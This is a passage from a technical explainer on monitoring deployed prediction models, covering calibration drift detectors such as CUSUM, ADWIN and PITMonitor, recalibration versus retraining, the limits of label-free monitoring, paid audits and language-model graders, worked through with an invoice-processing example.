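An alarm set at two standard errors goes off about 5% of the time when nothing is wrong. That may be acceptable for a single check, but a monitor checks repeatedly. If the company tests each day's outcomes separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. If it tests ten bins a day, the chance is already 40% on the first day. Checks on a moving window overlap, so their false alarms tend to cluster and the chance of at least one grows more slowly, but it still grows for as long as the monitor runs.

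A company can use a stricter significance level for each check. Dividing 5% by 30 keeps the chance of any false alarm over 30 checks below 5%, but detecting the 5-point gap then takes about 355 outcomes instead of 144. The company also has to decide in advance how many checks it will make, because the 5% limit is no longer guaranteed if it checks again on day 31.

### Control charts and adaptive windows

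A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a method from industrial quality control, adds up evidence over time instead of judging each day separately. Franck and colleagues designed one for calibration. The analyst specifies a fault to detect, for example that the true odds are half of what the scores imply. A score of 0.9 implies odds of 9 to 1, so under this fault the true odds would be 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.818.

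Each outcome then adds the logarithm of a ratio, its probability under the fault divided by its probability under the original score. A right entry adds log(0.818 / 0.9) = −0.095, and a wrong one adds log(0.182 / 0.1) = 0.598. If the score is calibrated, the total falls by an average of 0.026 per entry. If accuracy has dropped to 0.818, the total rises by an average of 0.031. The chart follows

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

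where Wₜ is the latest addition. Because the total can't go below zero, a long good record does not delay a later alarm.

Franck and colleagues set the alarm limit by simulation. At each step, a program draws thousands of sets of outcomes as if the scores were calibrated, then sets the limit so that a fixed share of the simulated totals exceeds it. With a share of 0.5%, a calibrated system should run for an average of 200 steps before a false alarm, and in tests with one outcome per step the average was 225 to 234. When the researchers doubled or halved the odds, or made the scores too extreme or not extreme enough by a factor of two, the alarm came after 28 to 43 outcomes on average. They drew the scores evenly from 0 to 1. An outcome scored near 0.9 provides less evidence than average about doubled or halved odds, but more about scores that are too extreme. A company with mostly high scores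 should therefore expect longer delays in detecting doubled or halved odds.

They also tried the chart on their classifier of vehicles and animals, which they had trained and recalibrated without any birds or planes. The chart raised no alarm during 3,500 images of the familiar kinds. After that, half of the images showed birds or planes, and the chart raised an alarm at the 33rd image after the change. This chart was designed to detect scores that are too extreme. A chart for event rates above the predictions also caught the fault, but charts for the two opposite faults did not. An analyst who doesn't know which fault to expect therefore has to run several charts and either accept more false alarms or raise each chart's alarm threshold.

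Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) needs no such choice. It keeps a window of recent values, such as whether each decision was wrong, and tries every split of the window into an older and a newer part. *A survey on detecting healthcare concept drift in AI/ML models* explains that ADWIN compares the difference between the two parts' mean error rates with a threshold derived from the Hoeffding bound, which limits how far an average is likely to stray by chance. If the difference exceeds the threshold, ADWIN drops the oldest values. The window therefore grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change.

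A detector that tracks only the error rate can miss calibration loss. If a new version of the invoice model gives scores of 0.99 where the old one gave 0.9, but is still right 90% of the time, the error rate doesn't change. ADWIN could catch this if the company gave it the difference between outcome and score instead of the error rate.

### How PITMonitor works

A control chart will eventually raise a false alarm even if the system stays calibrated forever. PITMonitor, which Farran (2026) introduces in *When Your Model Stops Working*, limits the chance that this ever happens. It works in five steps:

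1. **Transform the outcome.** PITMonitor finds the share of the model's predicted distribution that lies at or below the actual outcome. If a model expects a payment after 30 days with a standard deviation of 5, and the payment takes 35 days, a normal distribution gives 0.84. Statisticians call this the probability integral transform (PIT). For a calibrated model, the values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A yes-or-no outcome needs a random draw as well. With a score of 0.9, a wrong entry gets a random value below 0.1 and a right one gets a random value above it.
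2. **Rank it against the past.** If nothing has changed, the newest value is equally likely to take any place among the values so far. PITMonitor divides the rank by the number of values, with a small random adjustment. If the 100th value is the third smallest, the result lies between 0.02 and 0.03.
3. **Bet against even ranks.** PITMonitor divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and bets more on bins where earlier ranks fell often. Take four bins with counts of 5, 1, 1 and 1, including a starting count of 1 in each. For every unit staked, the bet pays 4 × 5/8 = 2.5 if the next rank falls in the first bin and 0.5 otherwise. If ranks are even, the average payoff is 0.25 × 2.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet gains nothing on average. If 60% of ranks now fall in the first bin, the average payoff is 1.7.
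4. **Combine the possible starting times.** Nobody knows when a change will begin, so PITMonitor splits one unit of money among bets that start at every possible observation. The bet starting at observation τ gets 1/(τ(τ + 1)), and these shares add up to 1. The running total needs only one multiplication and one addition per outcome: Mₜ = eₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + wₜ), where eₜ is the latest payoff and wₜ is the share that starts at time t.
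5. **Raise an alarm at 1/α.** Here α is the highest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. At 5%, the alarm goes off when the total reaches 20.

The bound holds at all times because nobody can expect to make money from fair bets. Let q be the chance that the total ever reaches 20 while the model is stable. A gambler who starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20 ends up with at least 20q on average. Fair bets cannot raise that average above 1, so q is at most 1/20. This general result, Ville's inequality, holds however often anyone checks the total and whenever they stop. Separate daily tests each add a new chance of a false alarm, whereas PITMonitor checks the same running total every time.

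### A test in which ADWIN did better

Farran compared PITMonitor with seven standard detectors on 10,000 simulated streams. In each stream, a neural network predicted a numeric outcome for 2,500 samples before a change and 2,500 after it. The change was sudden in one scenario and gradual in another, where old and new conditions were mixed for 500 samples. In the third, the change affected only part of the input range at first and expanded in stages. Delays are averages, measured in samples.

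| Detector | False alarms | Detected: sudden, gradual, local | Delay: sudden | Delay: gradual | Delay: local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 96.2%, 96.2% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 99.1%, 99.1% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0%, 94.0%, 52.5% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 90.0%, 22.0% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 |

ADWIN was better on every measure. Each run stopped at its first alarm, so a stream with a false alarm could not also count as a detection. The detection and false-alarm percentages add up to 100 for both ADWIN and PITMonitor, so both detected the change in every stream where they had not already raised a false alarm. The delay is the difference that matters in practice. At 20 audited entries a week, 115 samples take about six weeks and 1,919 take almost two years.

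The other four detectors raised a false alarm in more than 90% of streams, but Farran ran all seven with their software library's default settings. One of the four, Page-Hinkley, is a form of CUSUM and raised false alarms in 99.6% of streams. The CUSUM chart for calibration came close to its intended false-alarm rate because its designers fitted the limits to the scores.

PITMonitor's guarantee covers streams of any length, whereas ADWIN's 0.9% was measured over 2,500 samples of one kind of data. If ADWIN's false alarms continued at that rate, the chance of at least one would reach about 60% over 250,000 samples. PITMonitor had already reached 3.8% in the test, so its 5% bound leaves little more than one point for all later samples. The guarantee is valuable when an alarm stops an expensive process and the monitor will run for years. A company with a few thousand audited decisions would probably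 do better with ADWIN. Farran suggests pairing PITMonitor with a faster detector. An alarm from the faster detector could then prompt a closer look, and one from PITMonitor could justify stopping automatic release.

The guarantee also assumes that the transformed outcomes are independent and have the same distribution when there is no real change. Invoices that are harder at the end of every month would break that assumption. The simulated streams were designed to be stable before the change, so they did not test the assumption.

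### What PITMonitor misses

PITMonitor compares a model with its own past. The invoice model's predictions with a score of 0.9 were right only 80% of the time. If that was true from the first day, the ranks stay even and no alarm goes off. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses similar bets to test calibration itself, so its method can detect a stable error. But no real model is perfectly calibrated, and with enough data such a test can also flag errors too small to affect any decision. A company could correct the scores first and then use PITMonitor to watch for changes.

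Detecting calibration loss requires stronger evidence when forecasts overlap in time. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) applies the method of Arnold and colleagues to weather forecasts issued k days ahead and increases the alarm limit from 1/α to e × log(k)/α, where e is about 2.718. For forecasts a week ahead and a 5% level, the limit increases from 20 to about 106.

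PITMonitor also raises an alarm when calibration improves, because any change in the transformed outcomes makes the ranks uneven. After an alarm, an analyst has to look at the distribution of the transformed outcomes to see whether calibration got better or worse. Deliberately correcting the scores may also set off an alarm, so the company should restart the monitor afterwards.

Late changes are harder to detect. All the bets that start from observation 1,000 onwards share a thousandth of the money, so they have to grow 20,000-fold to raise an alarm by themselves. PITMonitor also ranks each outcome against earlier ones, so as outcomes from after the change accumulate, the ranks gradually become even again. Farran suggests using fewer bins or periodically resetting the bin counts. Restarting the whole monitor each month would also help, but each month would then have a 5% chance of a false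 alarm, and the chance of at least one could reach 46% over a year.

### Four ways to correct a score

The simplest recalibration, an intercept correction, adds one number to every score's log-odds. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one number, which makes all scores more or less extreme. Logistic recalibration fits both an intercept and a slope. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, with as many steps as the data support. The table shows the result of each method on the 1,000 audited invoices.

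| Correction | 0.9 becomes | 0.6 becomes | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| Intercept | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.073 |
| Temperature (1.55) | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.017 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |

The intercept correction makes the average score match the overall accuracy of 72%, but it lowers the score of the 0.6 group, which was already right, and ECE rises. The correction still improves the company's decisions. The first group's score of 0.86 is below the company's threshold of 0.889, so that group now goes to the clerk, which saves 480. The zeros in the last two rows are too good to expect in practice, because each correction was tested on the same entries used to fit it.

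Adjusting the intercept alone is enough when the overall rate has changed and little else has. For example, *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* (2026) reports that at an outside hospital group the model had a slope of 1.04, close to ideal, but an intercept of 0.36, so the true odds were about 1.4 times the predicted ones. Recalibrating both lowered ECE from 0.030 to 0.008, though the slope needed little correction.

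Temperature scaling suits an overconfident model, whose scores are too high above 0.5 and too low below it. It cannot correct for a change in the overall outcome rate, because a score of 0.5 always stays at 0.5. Logistic recalibration corrects both problems.

Isotonic regression can correct errors of other shapes, such as a score that is accurate at 0.6 and 0.9 but too high at 0.75. If three equal groups with scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 turn out right 75%, 65% and 85% of the time, it gives the first two groups the same corrected score of 0.7, because a higher original score can't get a lower corrected score. This flexibility makes it sensitive to noise. If the 12 entries with the highest scores all happen to be right, they get a corrected score of 1.0.

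Even a correction that estimates only an intercept can be uncertain. With 200 outcomes scored 0.9, the intercept has a standard error of about 0.24, so the 95% range runs from about 0.6 to 1.6 times the estimated odds. Adding older outcomes would reduce the noise, but they may no longer apply. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if an outcome becomes steadily more common over five years, a model fitted to all five years matches the middle of the period rather than the end. A correction fitted to a long window lags in the same way.

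### Recalibrating or retraining

Recalibration cannot restore a lost ability to tell good cases from bad ones. Adjusting an intercept, a temperature or a positive slope leaves the order of the scores unchanged, and isotonic regression can only merge neighbouring scores. If the risky invoices used to be handwritten and are now scanned, correcting the score alone will not separate them from the safe ones. *Learning from drops*, a review of cancer prediction, therefore recommends recalibration when discrimination is intact and a wider revision when the links between inputs and outcomes have changed.

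In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compared the options on 1.35 million loans. They trained a default-prediction model on loans from before 2010 and followed it through nine yearly groups up to 2018. They assumed that retraining the model costs five times as much as recalibrating it.

| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean ECE | Cost |
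|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Isotonic recalibration every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Retraining every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 45 |
| One retraining, two recalibrations | 0.641 | 0.032 | 12 |
| One retraining, one recalibration | 0.641 | 0.026 | 11 |

Yearly recalibration improved ECE almost as much as yearly retraining but did not improve discrimination. A single retraining produced more than half of the gain in AUC. Rahman and Tabassum prefer the policy with two recalibrations because its AUC and ECE changed least from year to year. But stability has little value if the scores are consistently worse, and the policy with one recalibration was better calibrated and required fewer resources.

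They also found that performance changed more from year to year with yearly recalibration than with no updates, by an average of 0.042 against 0.032. Each new staircase may fit some of the previous year's noise, but nine years are too few to establish this, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. They chose the thresholds for the mixed policies from the same nine years, which makes those policies look better than they are. Each yearly correction used the outcomes of the previous year's loans, although a real lender might still be waiting for many of those outcomes.

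Retraining can also make a model worse when data are scarce. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* reports three updates of a model for Chinese patients after lung surgery. The first lowered the intercept from −2.465 to −3.119, which roughly halves the predicted odds of complications. The second also multiplied every coefficient by about 1.34. The third re-estimated every coefficient, which changed the one for open-chest surgery from 0.497 to −0.917. Such surgery raised the odds of complications by 64% in the original model but lowered them by 60% in the refitted one. AUC rose only from 0.694 to 0.703 (95% interval 0.644 to 0.762), so there is little evidence that this reversal improved the model.

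An analyst can use a statistical test to choose how extensively to update a model. *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) presents a test for choosing among updating methods that accounts for overfitting and sample size. It works for both regression and machine-learning models. Jenkins and colleagues cite a similar test that sometimes selected a full revision over the simplest correction, a new intercept, even with few patients.

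### A hospital model that updates itself

Levy and colleagues monitored their COVID-19 survival models and corrected them automatically. Every 500 patients, a program measured each model's calibration error on the latest 2,000 patients and updated the model if the error exceeded 0.03. It included patients only after their 28-day follow-up had ended. The table gives the results over 25,677 patients for the main model and the boosted decision trees.

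| Update | Main model: error | Main model: AUC | Trees: error | Trees: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.758 | 0.109 | 0.762 |
| Intercept | 0.021 | 0.753 | 0.015 | 0.759 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.016 | 0.755 | 0.016 | 0.759 |
| Retraining, same predictors | 0.014 | 0.749 | 0.015 | 0.749 |
| Retraining, new choice of predictors | 0.019 | 0.758 | 0.017 | 0.736 |

Every update removed most of the calibration error. Retraining gained almost nothing over recalibration, and for the trees it lowered AUC, probably because 2,000 patients is a small sample for a flexible model. The loan study had far more data and found the opposite. AUC also fell slightly after an intercept correction. This correction can change the order of patients from different periods, because their scores received different corrections, although it keeps the order within each period.

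Updating the models made their predictions generally useful. Without the updates, using the predictions would have led to worse decisions, over a wide range of risk thresholds, than treating all patients alike.

The program raises an alarm when the error exceeds a set limit, rather than using a statistical test, and it checks again after every 500 patients. That is reasonable here because a false alarm leads only to a small, unneeded adjustment. PITMonitor's bound would matter more if each alarm took the model out of service. Levy and colleagues replayed recorded cases rather than running the program live. Clinical teams used the survival score for triage and planning during the pandemic, so it may have influenced the outcomes used for the updates.

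### When recalibration hides the fault

Automatic correction can restore calibration without fixing the cause of the problem. Suppose that 480 of the 600 invoices with a score of 0.9 came from familiar suppliers and 120 came from a new supplier. The model was right on 432 of the first group but only 48 of the second, or 80% overall. Recalibration changes 0.9 to 0.8, ECE falls to zero and the alarm stops. But 0.8 is wrong for both groups, since the model is right on 90% of the invoices from familiar suppliers and 40% of those from the new one.

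If an error costs 4 times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.75 and the company releases all 600 entries, with errors that cost as much as 480 reviews. Sending only the new supplier's invoices to the clerk would reduce the total to the cost of 312 reviews, 120 for the reviews themselves and 192 for the remaining errors. If the new supplier's share grows, the next recalibration will lower the score again, and the dashboard will still show good calibration while accuracy falls.

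For this reason, Franck and colleagues advise against simply recalibrating and carrying on after an alarm. They would first check whether somebody has changed the model, whether conditions such as the season differ from those in training, and whether new kinds of cases have appeared. In medicine, the model itself may be the cause, for example when a high score prompts treatment that prevents the predicted event.

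Automated laboratories face the same problem when an instrument drifts. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends measuring reference samples throughout an experiment and fixing the alarm limit before it starts. After an alarm, the laboratory should pause, set aside all data since the last valid check, recalibrate, and measure the references again before it resumes. It should also report whether its conclusions change without the discarded data. The invoice company could similarly run old invoices with known amounts through the model at regular intervals. If the results on those invoices change, the fault is in the model or the pipeline; otherwise, the new invoices probably differ from the old ones.

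To set aside the affected decisions, a company needs to estimate when the fault began. After an alarm, PITMonitor estimates this by finding the starting point after which the ranks look least even. In Farran's simulation, the estimate was off by an average of 1.2 samples for sudden changes and 6.8 for gradual ones. For changes that expanded in stages, it was off by an average of 1,839 samples, because the method tends to find the largest stage rather than the first. In such cases, a company that relied on the estimate would leave many of the earliest bad decisions unchecked.

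The company also has to decide whether the system may keep running during the investigation. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) bases this decision on an upper bound on the current error rate, calculated from a random sample of recent cases with known outcomes. If the bound is below a set limit, the system continues and may receive a low-effort correction such as recalibration. Otherwise, the system hands cases to people, and its operators restore an earlier version or retrain it.

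For the invoice company, with an error cost of 9, a sensible limit on the error rate is 11.1%. If a clerk checks 200 entries and finds 10 errors, the estimated rate is 5%, but a standard 95% bound for a single check adds 8.7 points, and the total of 13.7% is over the limit. At the same error rate, the clerk would have to check about 410 entries to bring the bound below the limit. Lamaakal and colleagues need a wider margin because their bound has to hold over many checks. The bound covers only the average error rate, so a small group, such as the new supplier's invoices, can have a much higher rate without pushing the average over the limit. To detect this, the company would have to sample that group separately.

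Storing the original score and every correction with the corrected score would make it easier to find a fault that the corrections hide. Monthly corrections of −0.1 to the intercept add up to −1.2 over a year, which cuts the odds to 30% of their original value. Each correction looks harmless, and calibration measured on the corrected scores may never leave its normal range.

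## Judging decision quality before outcomes are known

Monitors that compare scores with outcomes cannot assess a decision until its outcome is known. The blind period is the time between a decision and when its ground truth arrives, and its length varies widely between fields.

| Field | What reveals the outcome | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | Customer reports, then disputes and investigations | Days or weeks for the first reports, 30 to 180 days for the rest |
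| Consumer credit | The borrower repays or defaults | 12 to 36 months |
| Medicine | The predicted condition appears or does not | Often months or years |

Solozobov (2026) gathers these delays from other work in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* and a companion paper, so they are rough guides. They also depend on what a model predicts. For example, the COVID-19 survival models at Northwell had a blind period of only 28 days.

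Say the invoice company posts 1,000 entries a week, releases 600 without review, and learns about errors 13 weeks later, when suppliers dispute their payments. If accuracy among the released entries drops from 90% to 80%, the company will release 7,800 entries with 780 extra errors before the first dispute from that period arrives.

Early outcomes can give a first estimate. If 40% of frauds are normally reported within ten days, a bank that has 20 reports by then can expect about 50 frauds in total. But if a new app leads customers to check their payments sooner, so that 60% of frauds are reported within ten days, those 20 reports mean only about 33 frauds, and the bank's estimate is 50% too high. Solozobov adds that frauds reported early may differ from those reported late.

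### Estimating accuracy from the scores

With no outcomes at all, the simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence score. If the scores are calibrated, this average equals the expected accuracy. For the 1,000 audited invoices, the estimate is

(600 × 0.9 + 400 × 0.6) / 1,000 = 0.78

The true accuracy was 72%, so the estimate is 6 points too high.

The same method can estimate errors on each side of a release threshold. It correctly predicts 160 errors among the 400 entries that go to the clerk. Among the 600 released entries, which nobody checks, it predicts 60 errors, half the actual 120.

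The method is circular because it judges a system by assuming that the system's own scores are calibrated. It can still detect some changes. If the share of entries with a score of 0.9 falls from 60% to 30%, estimated accuracy falls from 78% to 69%, and true accuracy falls from 72% to 66%. But if the share stays at 60% and accuracy in the 0.9 group falls from 80% to 50%, true accuracy falls to 54% while the estimate stays at 78%.

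Recalibrating the scores on old outcomes first would turn 0.9 into 0.8 and give the correct answer of 72%. This relies on the last known calibration still holding while new outcomes are unknown, but provides no evidence that it does.

### What Kivimäki and colleagues prove and test

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that the average score is an unbiased estimate of accuracy when the scores are perfectly calibrated, and that its variance is at most 1/(4n) for n decisions. Two of the four authors work for NannyML, whose open-source monitoring software uses the method.

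They also derive a range for the number of right decisions in a batch. They treat each decision as an independent trial whose probability of success is its score, so a decision with score s adds s(1 − s) to the variance. For the invoices, the variance is 600 × 0.09 + 400 × 0.24 = 150, the standard deviation is about 12 entries, and the 95% range is 75.6% to 80.4% correct. The true figure of 72% is far below this range because the range accounts for chance but not for wrong scores.

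The first experiment drew scores at random, then drew each outcome with a probability equal to its score. As the share of high scores fell, accuracy dropped from 89.7% to 83.8%, and the average score tracked it. Because this setup guarantees calibrated scores, the result mainly checks the proof and is a weaker test of the method.

In the second, harder experiment, the researchers trained seven types of model on simulated cases with two inputs and recalibrated each on 25,000 further cases. They then raised the share of difficult cases from 20% to 60%, without changing the link between inputs and outcomes, and estimated accuracy from batches of 500. The table shows five of the models in the scenario where a curved boundary separates the two outcomes. Calibration error is ECE with equal-sized bins, and the last column is the average error of the accuracy estimate after the shift, in percentage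 points.

| Model | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.1%, 51.8% | 0.1 | 27.2 | 26.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 80.1%, 51.8% | 0.4 | 16.2 | 15.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.3%, 85.5% | 1.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Random forest | 90.6%, 84.4% | 1.1 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 92.0%, 87.0% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

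Logistic regression had the lowest calibration error before the shift and the worst estimate after it. Its accuracy fell to little better than a coin toss, but its average score must have stayed near 79%. So good calibration at launch does not show that the estimate will stay accurate when only the mix of cases changes. The estimates for the other models in the table were accurate enough to be useful.

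Kivimäki and colleagues report that, after recalibration, calibration error and the error of the estimate had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Part of this relationship follows mathematically, because the difference between the average score and accuracy can't exceed the calibration error. The two failing models probably account for much of the 0.99 correlation.

An alternative is to subtract the last known gap from the average score. The invoice company would subtract 6 points from 78% and get 72%. This is more accurate than the plain average as long as more than half of the old gap remains. If the gap shrinks from 6 points to 5, for example, the plain average is wrong by 5 points and the adjusted one by only 1. Kivimäki and colleagues argue that the adjustment helps only if the model becomes even more overconfident or underconfident than before, which is too strict.

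All these experiments used simulated data. The researchers looked for real tabular data where only the mix of cases had changed, but in every dataset in the one benchmark they found, the way outcomes depend on inputs had changed too. They advise using the method only where nobody expects such changes, and acknowledge that nobody can reliably check for them without outcomes.

### Two worlds with the same data

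Of the 600 invoices with a score of 0.9, 540 might have correct entries. But if a new tax rule has made many of the amounts wrong, only 300 might be correct. The invoices, entries and scores would be identical in both cases, so no monitor without outcomes could tell them apart.

A monitor that reads only inputs and scores receives the same data in the good world and the bad world, so it is equally likely to raise an alarm in either. Its chance of detecting the fault therefore equals its chance of a false alarm. More data, a better statistical test or a combination of twenty such monitors would not help.

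Avoiding this conclusion requires either an added assumption, for example that harmful changes always alter the inputs too, or outside information, such as the news that tax rules have changed.

Solozobov lists seven kinds of indirect evidence and rates how well each detects a change in the link between inputs and outcomes. Customer complaints, staff overrides and early fraud reports get a moderate rating, which makes sense because they contain some information about outcomes. Disagreement between models gets the same rating, but if the models are fixed, their disagreement depends only on the inputs, so it cannot show whether the link has changed. It could help only if one of the models was trained on recent outcomes.

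Even a monitor that uses outcomes can miss some changes. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs changes that a conformal test martingale cannot detect. This type of monitor bets against even ranks, much as PITMonitor does. In the paper's example, the average input and average outcome both change, but the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same. If the input and outcome have equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, the average input could rise by 2 and the average outcome by 1 without affecting the monitor. Missing this change is harmless if the model was right for every input, because it would still be right. The tax rule is the opposite case, since the inputs stay the same but their relationship to the outcomes changes.

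### An experiment on fraud data

Solozobov tested label-free monitoring on a public set of 590,540 online transactions over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days and monitored it over five later 30-day periods. The monitors tracked the distributions of the model's scores and of 52 inputs, as well as the model's uncertainty.

He then added artificial changes that grew from period to period. One version added noise to three inputs. A second added noise and changed some of the fraud labels. A third left the inputs alone and relabelled a growing share of frauds as legitimate. The table includes F1, a score that combines the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent with the share of frauds that the model flags, so higher is better.

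| Change | Periods with detection | F1, first period | F1, last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.178 | 0.142 |
| Noise in inputs | 5 of 5 | 0.179 | 0.123 |
| Noise and changed labels | 5 of 5 | 0.171 | 0.041 |
| Changed labels only | 0 of 5 | 0.162 | 0.008 |

The monitors detected noise in the first period that had not harmed the model. They then missed the change in the last period that reduced F1 from 0.142 to 0.008. Only the labels differed in that period, so every monitor gave exactly the same readings as it had on the unchanged data.

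The perfect detection rate in the first two versions is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the noise was easy to find. The inputs scored between 12.9 and 15.1 on the population stability index (PSI), a common measure of shift, and the alarm threshold was 0.25. Solozobov also counted a change as detected if his overall score fell more than 0.05 below its value for the same period without the change. An operator can't make that comparison, because they have no unchanged copy of the same month.

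The third version changes the fraud rate as well as the link between inputs and outcomes, because relabelling frauds cuts the rate from 3.4% to 0.2% in the last period. When the model flags many more transactions than there are frauds, F1 falls roughly in proportion to the fraud rate. A 17-fold fall in the fraud rate would cut F1 from 0.142 to about 0.008 even if the model still caught the same share of the remaining frauds. The experiment confirms that the monitors can't detect changes in labels, but the drop in F1 does not show that the model became worse at finding fraud.

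### A sufficiency score built from definitions

The overall score in this experiment is meant to measure whether the available evidence is good enough to support decisions. Solozobov calls it evidence sufficiency and defines it as

S = A × (0.2C + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.2P)

- C is completeness, the share of decisions with known outcomes.
- F is freshness, which starts at 1 and halves about every 35 days without new outcomes.
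- R is reliability, for which he uses the model's F1.
- P is representativeness, which falls as the inputs move away from those of the first period.
- A is a penalty that applies when C is below 0.6 or R is below 0.15.

In a simulated blind period, the score fell to 0.418 by day 60 without any drift and to 0.242 with concept drift. The simulator took only its starting values from the fraud data, and the decline followed decay curves that Solozobov had built into it. He cites the gap as support for the claim that concept drift degrades sufficiency fastest, but the gap results from those curves and doesn't measure what happened to any evidence.

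The penalty threshold for R shows how much the result depends on such choices. The standard setting is 0.7, but Solozobov lowered it to 0.15 because his simple model had an F1 of only 0.133. With complete, fresh outcomes and unchanged inputs, the score starts at about 0.66 under his threshold and would start at 0.14 under the standard one.

That starting value also undermines the paper's suggestion to check outcomes at least every 30 days. The paper's reason is that ageing evidence alone takes the score below 0.8 in about that time, but on these settings the score is below 0.8 from the first day. A slower decay rate would also lengthen the interval. Solozobov acknowledges that the weights are heuristic and that the suggestion needs testing elsewhere.

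Two of the components, the share of decisions with known outcomes and the age of the latest outcome, are useful by themselves. A company can measure both directly and show them on its dashboard without choosing any weights.

### Alarms that never switch off

Solozobov's label-free detection study applied a similar method to 1.37 million consumer loans made between 2008 and 2018. He trained a model on the 2008 loans and ran four monitors on the loans from each later year. When he changed only the default labels, no monitor's reading changed in any of the ten years. The monitors never read labels, so this result was expected, and he presents it as a check that no labels had leaked into them.

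Without any artificial change to the inputs, the combined alarm score was 0.583 in 2009 and 2010, 0.833 in 2011, and 1.000, its maximum, in every year from 2012. Adding artificial noise to the inputs raised the score only in 2011, because after that it was already at its maximum. The individual readings still reacted to the noise, but Solozobov could see this only by comparing each year with and without it.

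The alarm had some basis, since the default rate rose from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017. Rahman and Tabassum also found that an old loan model ranked borrowers much less well than one retrained every year. But a score that stays at its maximum for seven years cannot show which years were worst or whether a new fault has appeared.

Part of the difficulty is that these monitors measure the size of a shift, not its effect. PSI takes the share of cases in each bin before and after a change, and adds up

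(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If the share of invoices with a score of 0.9 falls from 60% to 40%, and the rest have a score of 0.6, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.16. If the scores are calibrated, expected accuracy has fallen by 6 percentage points, but the PSI is still below the usual alarm level of 0.2. A larger change in an input that hardly affects the outcome would set off the alarm.

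When there are many cases, statistical tests have the opposite weakness and can flag shifts too small to matter. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 100,000 cases in each period, a gap of only 0.6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the shifts mattered in practice.

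### Buying some ground truth

A company can estimate its accuracy sooner by paying someone to establish the outcome for a random sample of decisions. If accuracy is near 90%, checking 400 cases gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±3 percentage points, and halving that interval takes four times as many cases. This method works even if the scores are miscalibrated or the inputs have changed.

The invoice company's sample has to include released entries. Of 400 entries with a score of 0.9, a calibrated model would get about 40 wrong, give or take 12, but the clerk would find about 80 errors. The checks would cost 400. The company was losing 480 on every 600 such entries it released instead of reviewing, so the audit would pay for itself within a week.

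The company can check some groups more heavily than others, provided it knows each entry's chance of selection. Suppose the clerk reviews all 400 entries with a score of 0.6 and finds 240 right. The clerk also checks a random tenth of the 600 released entries and finds 48 of 60 right. Pooling the results gives 288 out of 460, or 63%. But each checked entry from the released group represents ten entries, so the correct estimate is (240 + 480) / 1,000, or 72%.

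When a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome, the sample has to include cases the system would reject. The lender in the earlier example turned down everyone with a repayment score of 0.6, although 85% of them would have repaid. If the lender approved 100 of the 1,000 applicants at random, between 78% and 92% of those approved would probably repay, which is enough to show that 0.6 is far too low.

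Such an experiment can lose money. Suppose a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns. If 60% of the 100 loans are repaid, as the score of 0.6 predicts, the lender loses as much as 100 repaid loans would earn. If the true rate is 85%, the lender makes the profit of 25 repaid loans and learns that approving the other 900 applicants would have earned the profit of another 225.

A lender that approves loans at random still has to wait one to three years for the result. Audits shorten the wait only when the correct answer already exists and someone can check it, as with an invoice, a moderated post or a card payment that the bank can ask the customer about. Outside an approved trial, a hospital can't randomly leave high-risk patients untreated to test a score.

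Label-free monitors can still help decide which cases to check. A sudden shift in the inputs is a good reason to audit more of the affected cases that week, but auditing is still needed when the monitor detects no shift.

### Language models as graders

Because human checks are expensive, many developers use a second language model to judge the first one's work. This grader could compare each invoice with the posted entry and mark the entry right or wrong. It can check every entry within minutes, but its verdicts are not ground truth. Solozobov includes labels from other models among his seven kinds of indirect evidence. He warns that these labels need regular checks against real outcomes and that fraudsters may learn to satisfy the grader. He did not test them.

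A grader can fail correct entries and pass incorrect ones. Suppose it passes 95% of correct entries and 30% of incorrect ones. If the system's true accuracy is 72%, the grader passes 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.30 = 76.8% of all entries, so its raw pass rate overstates accuracy by almost 5 points.

If a is the share of right entries that the grader passes, b is the share of wrong entries that it passes, and g is the share of all entries that it passes, then

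true accuracy = (g − b) / (a − b)

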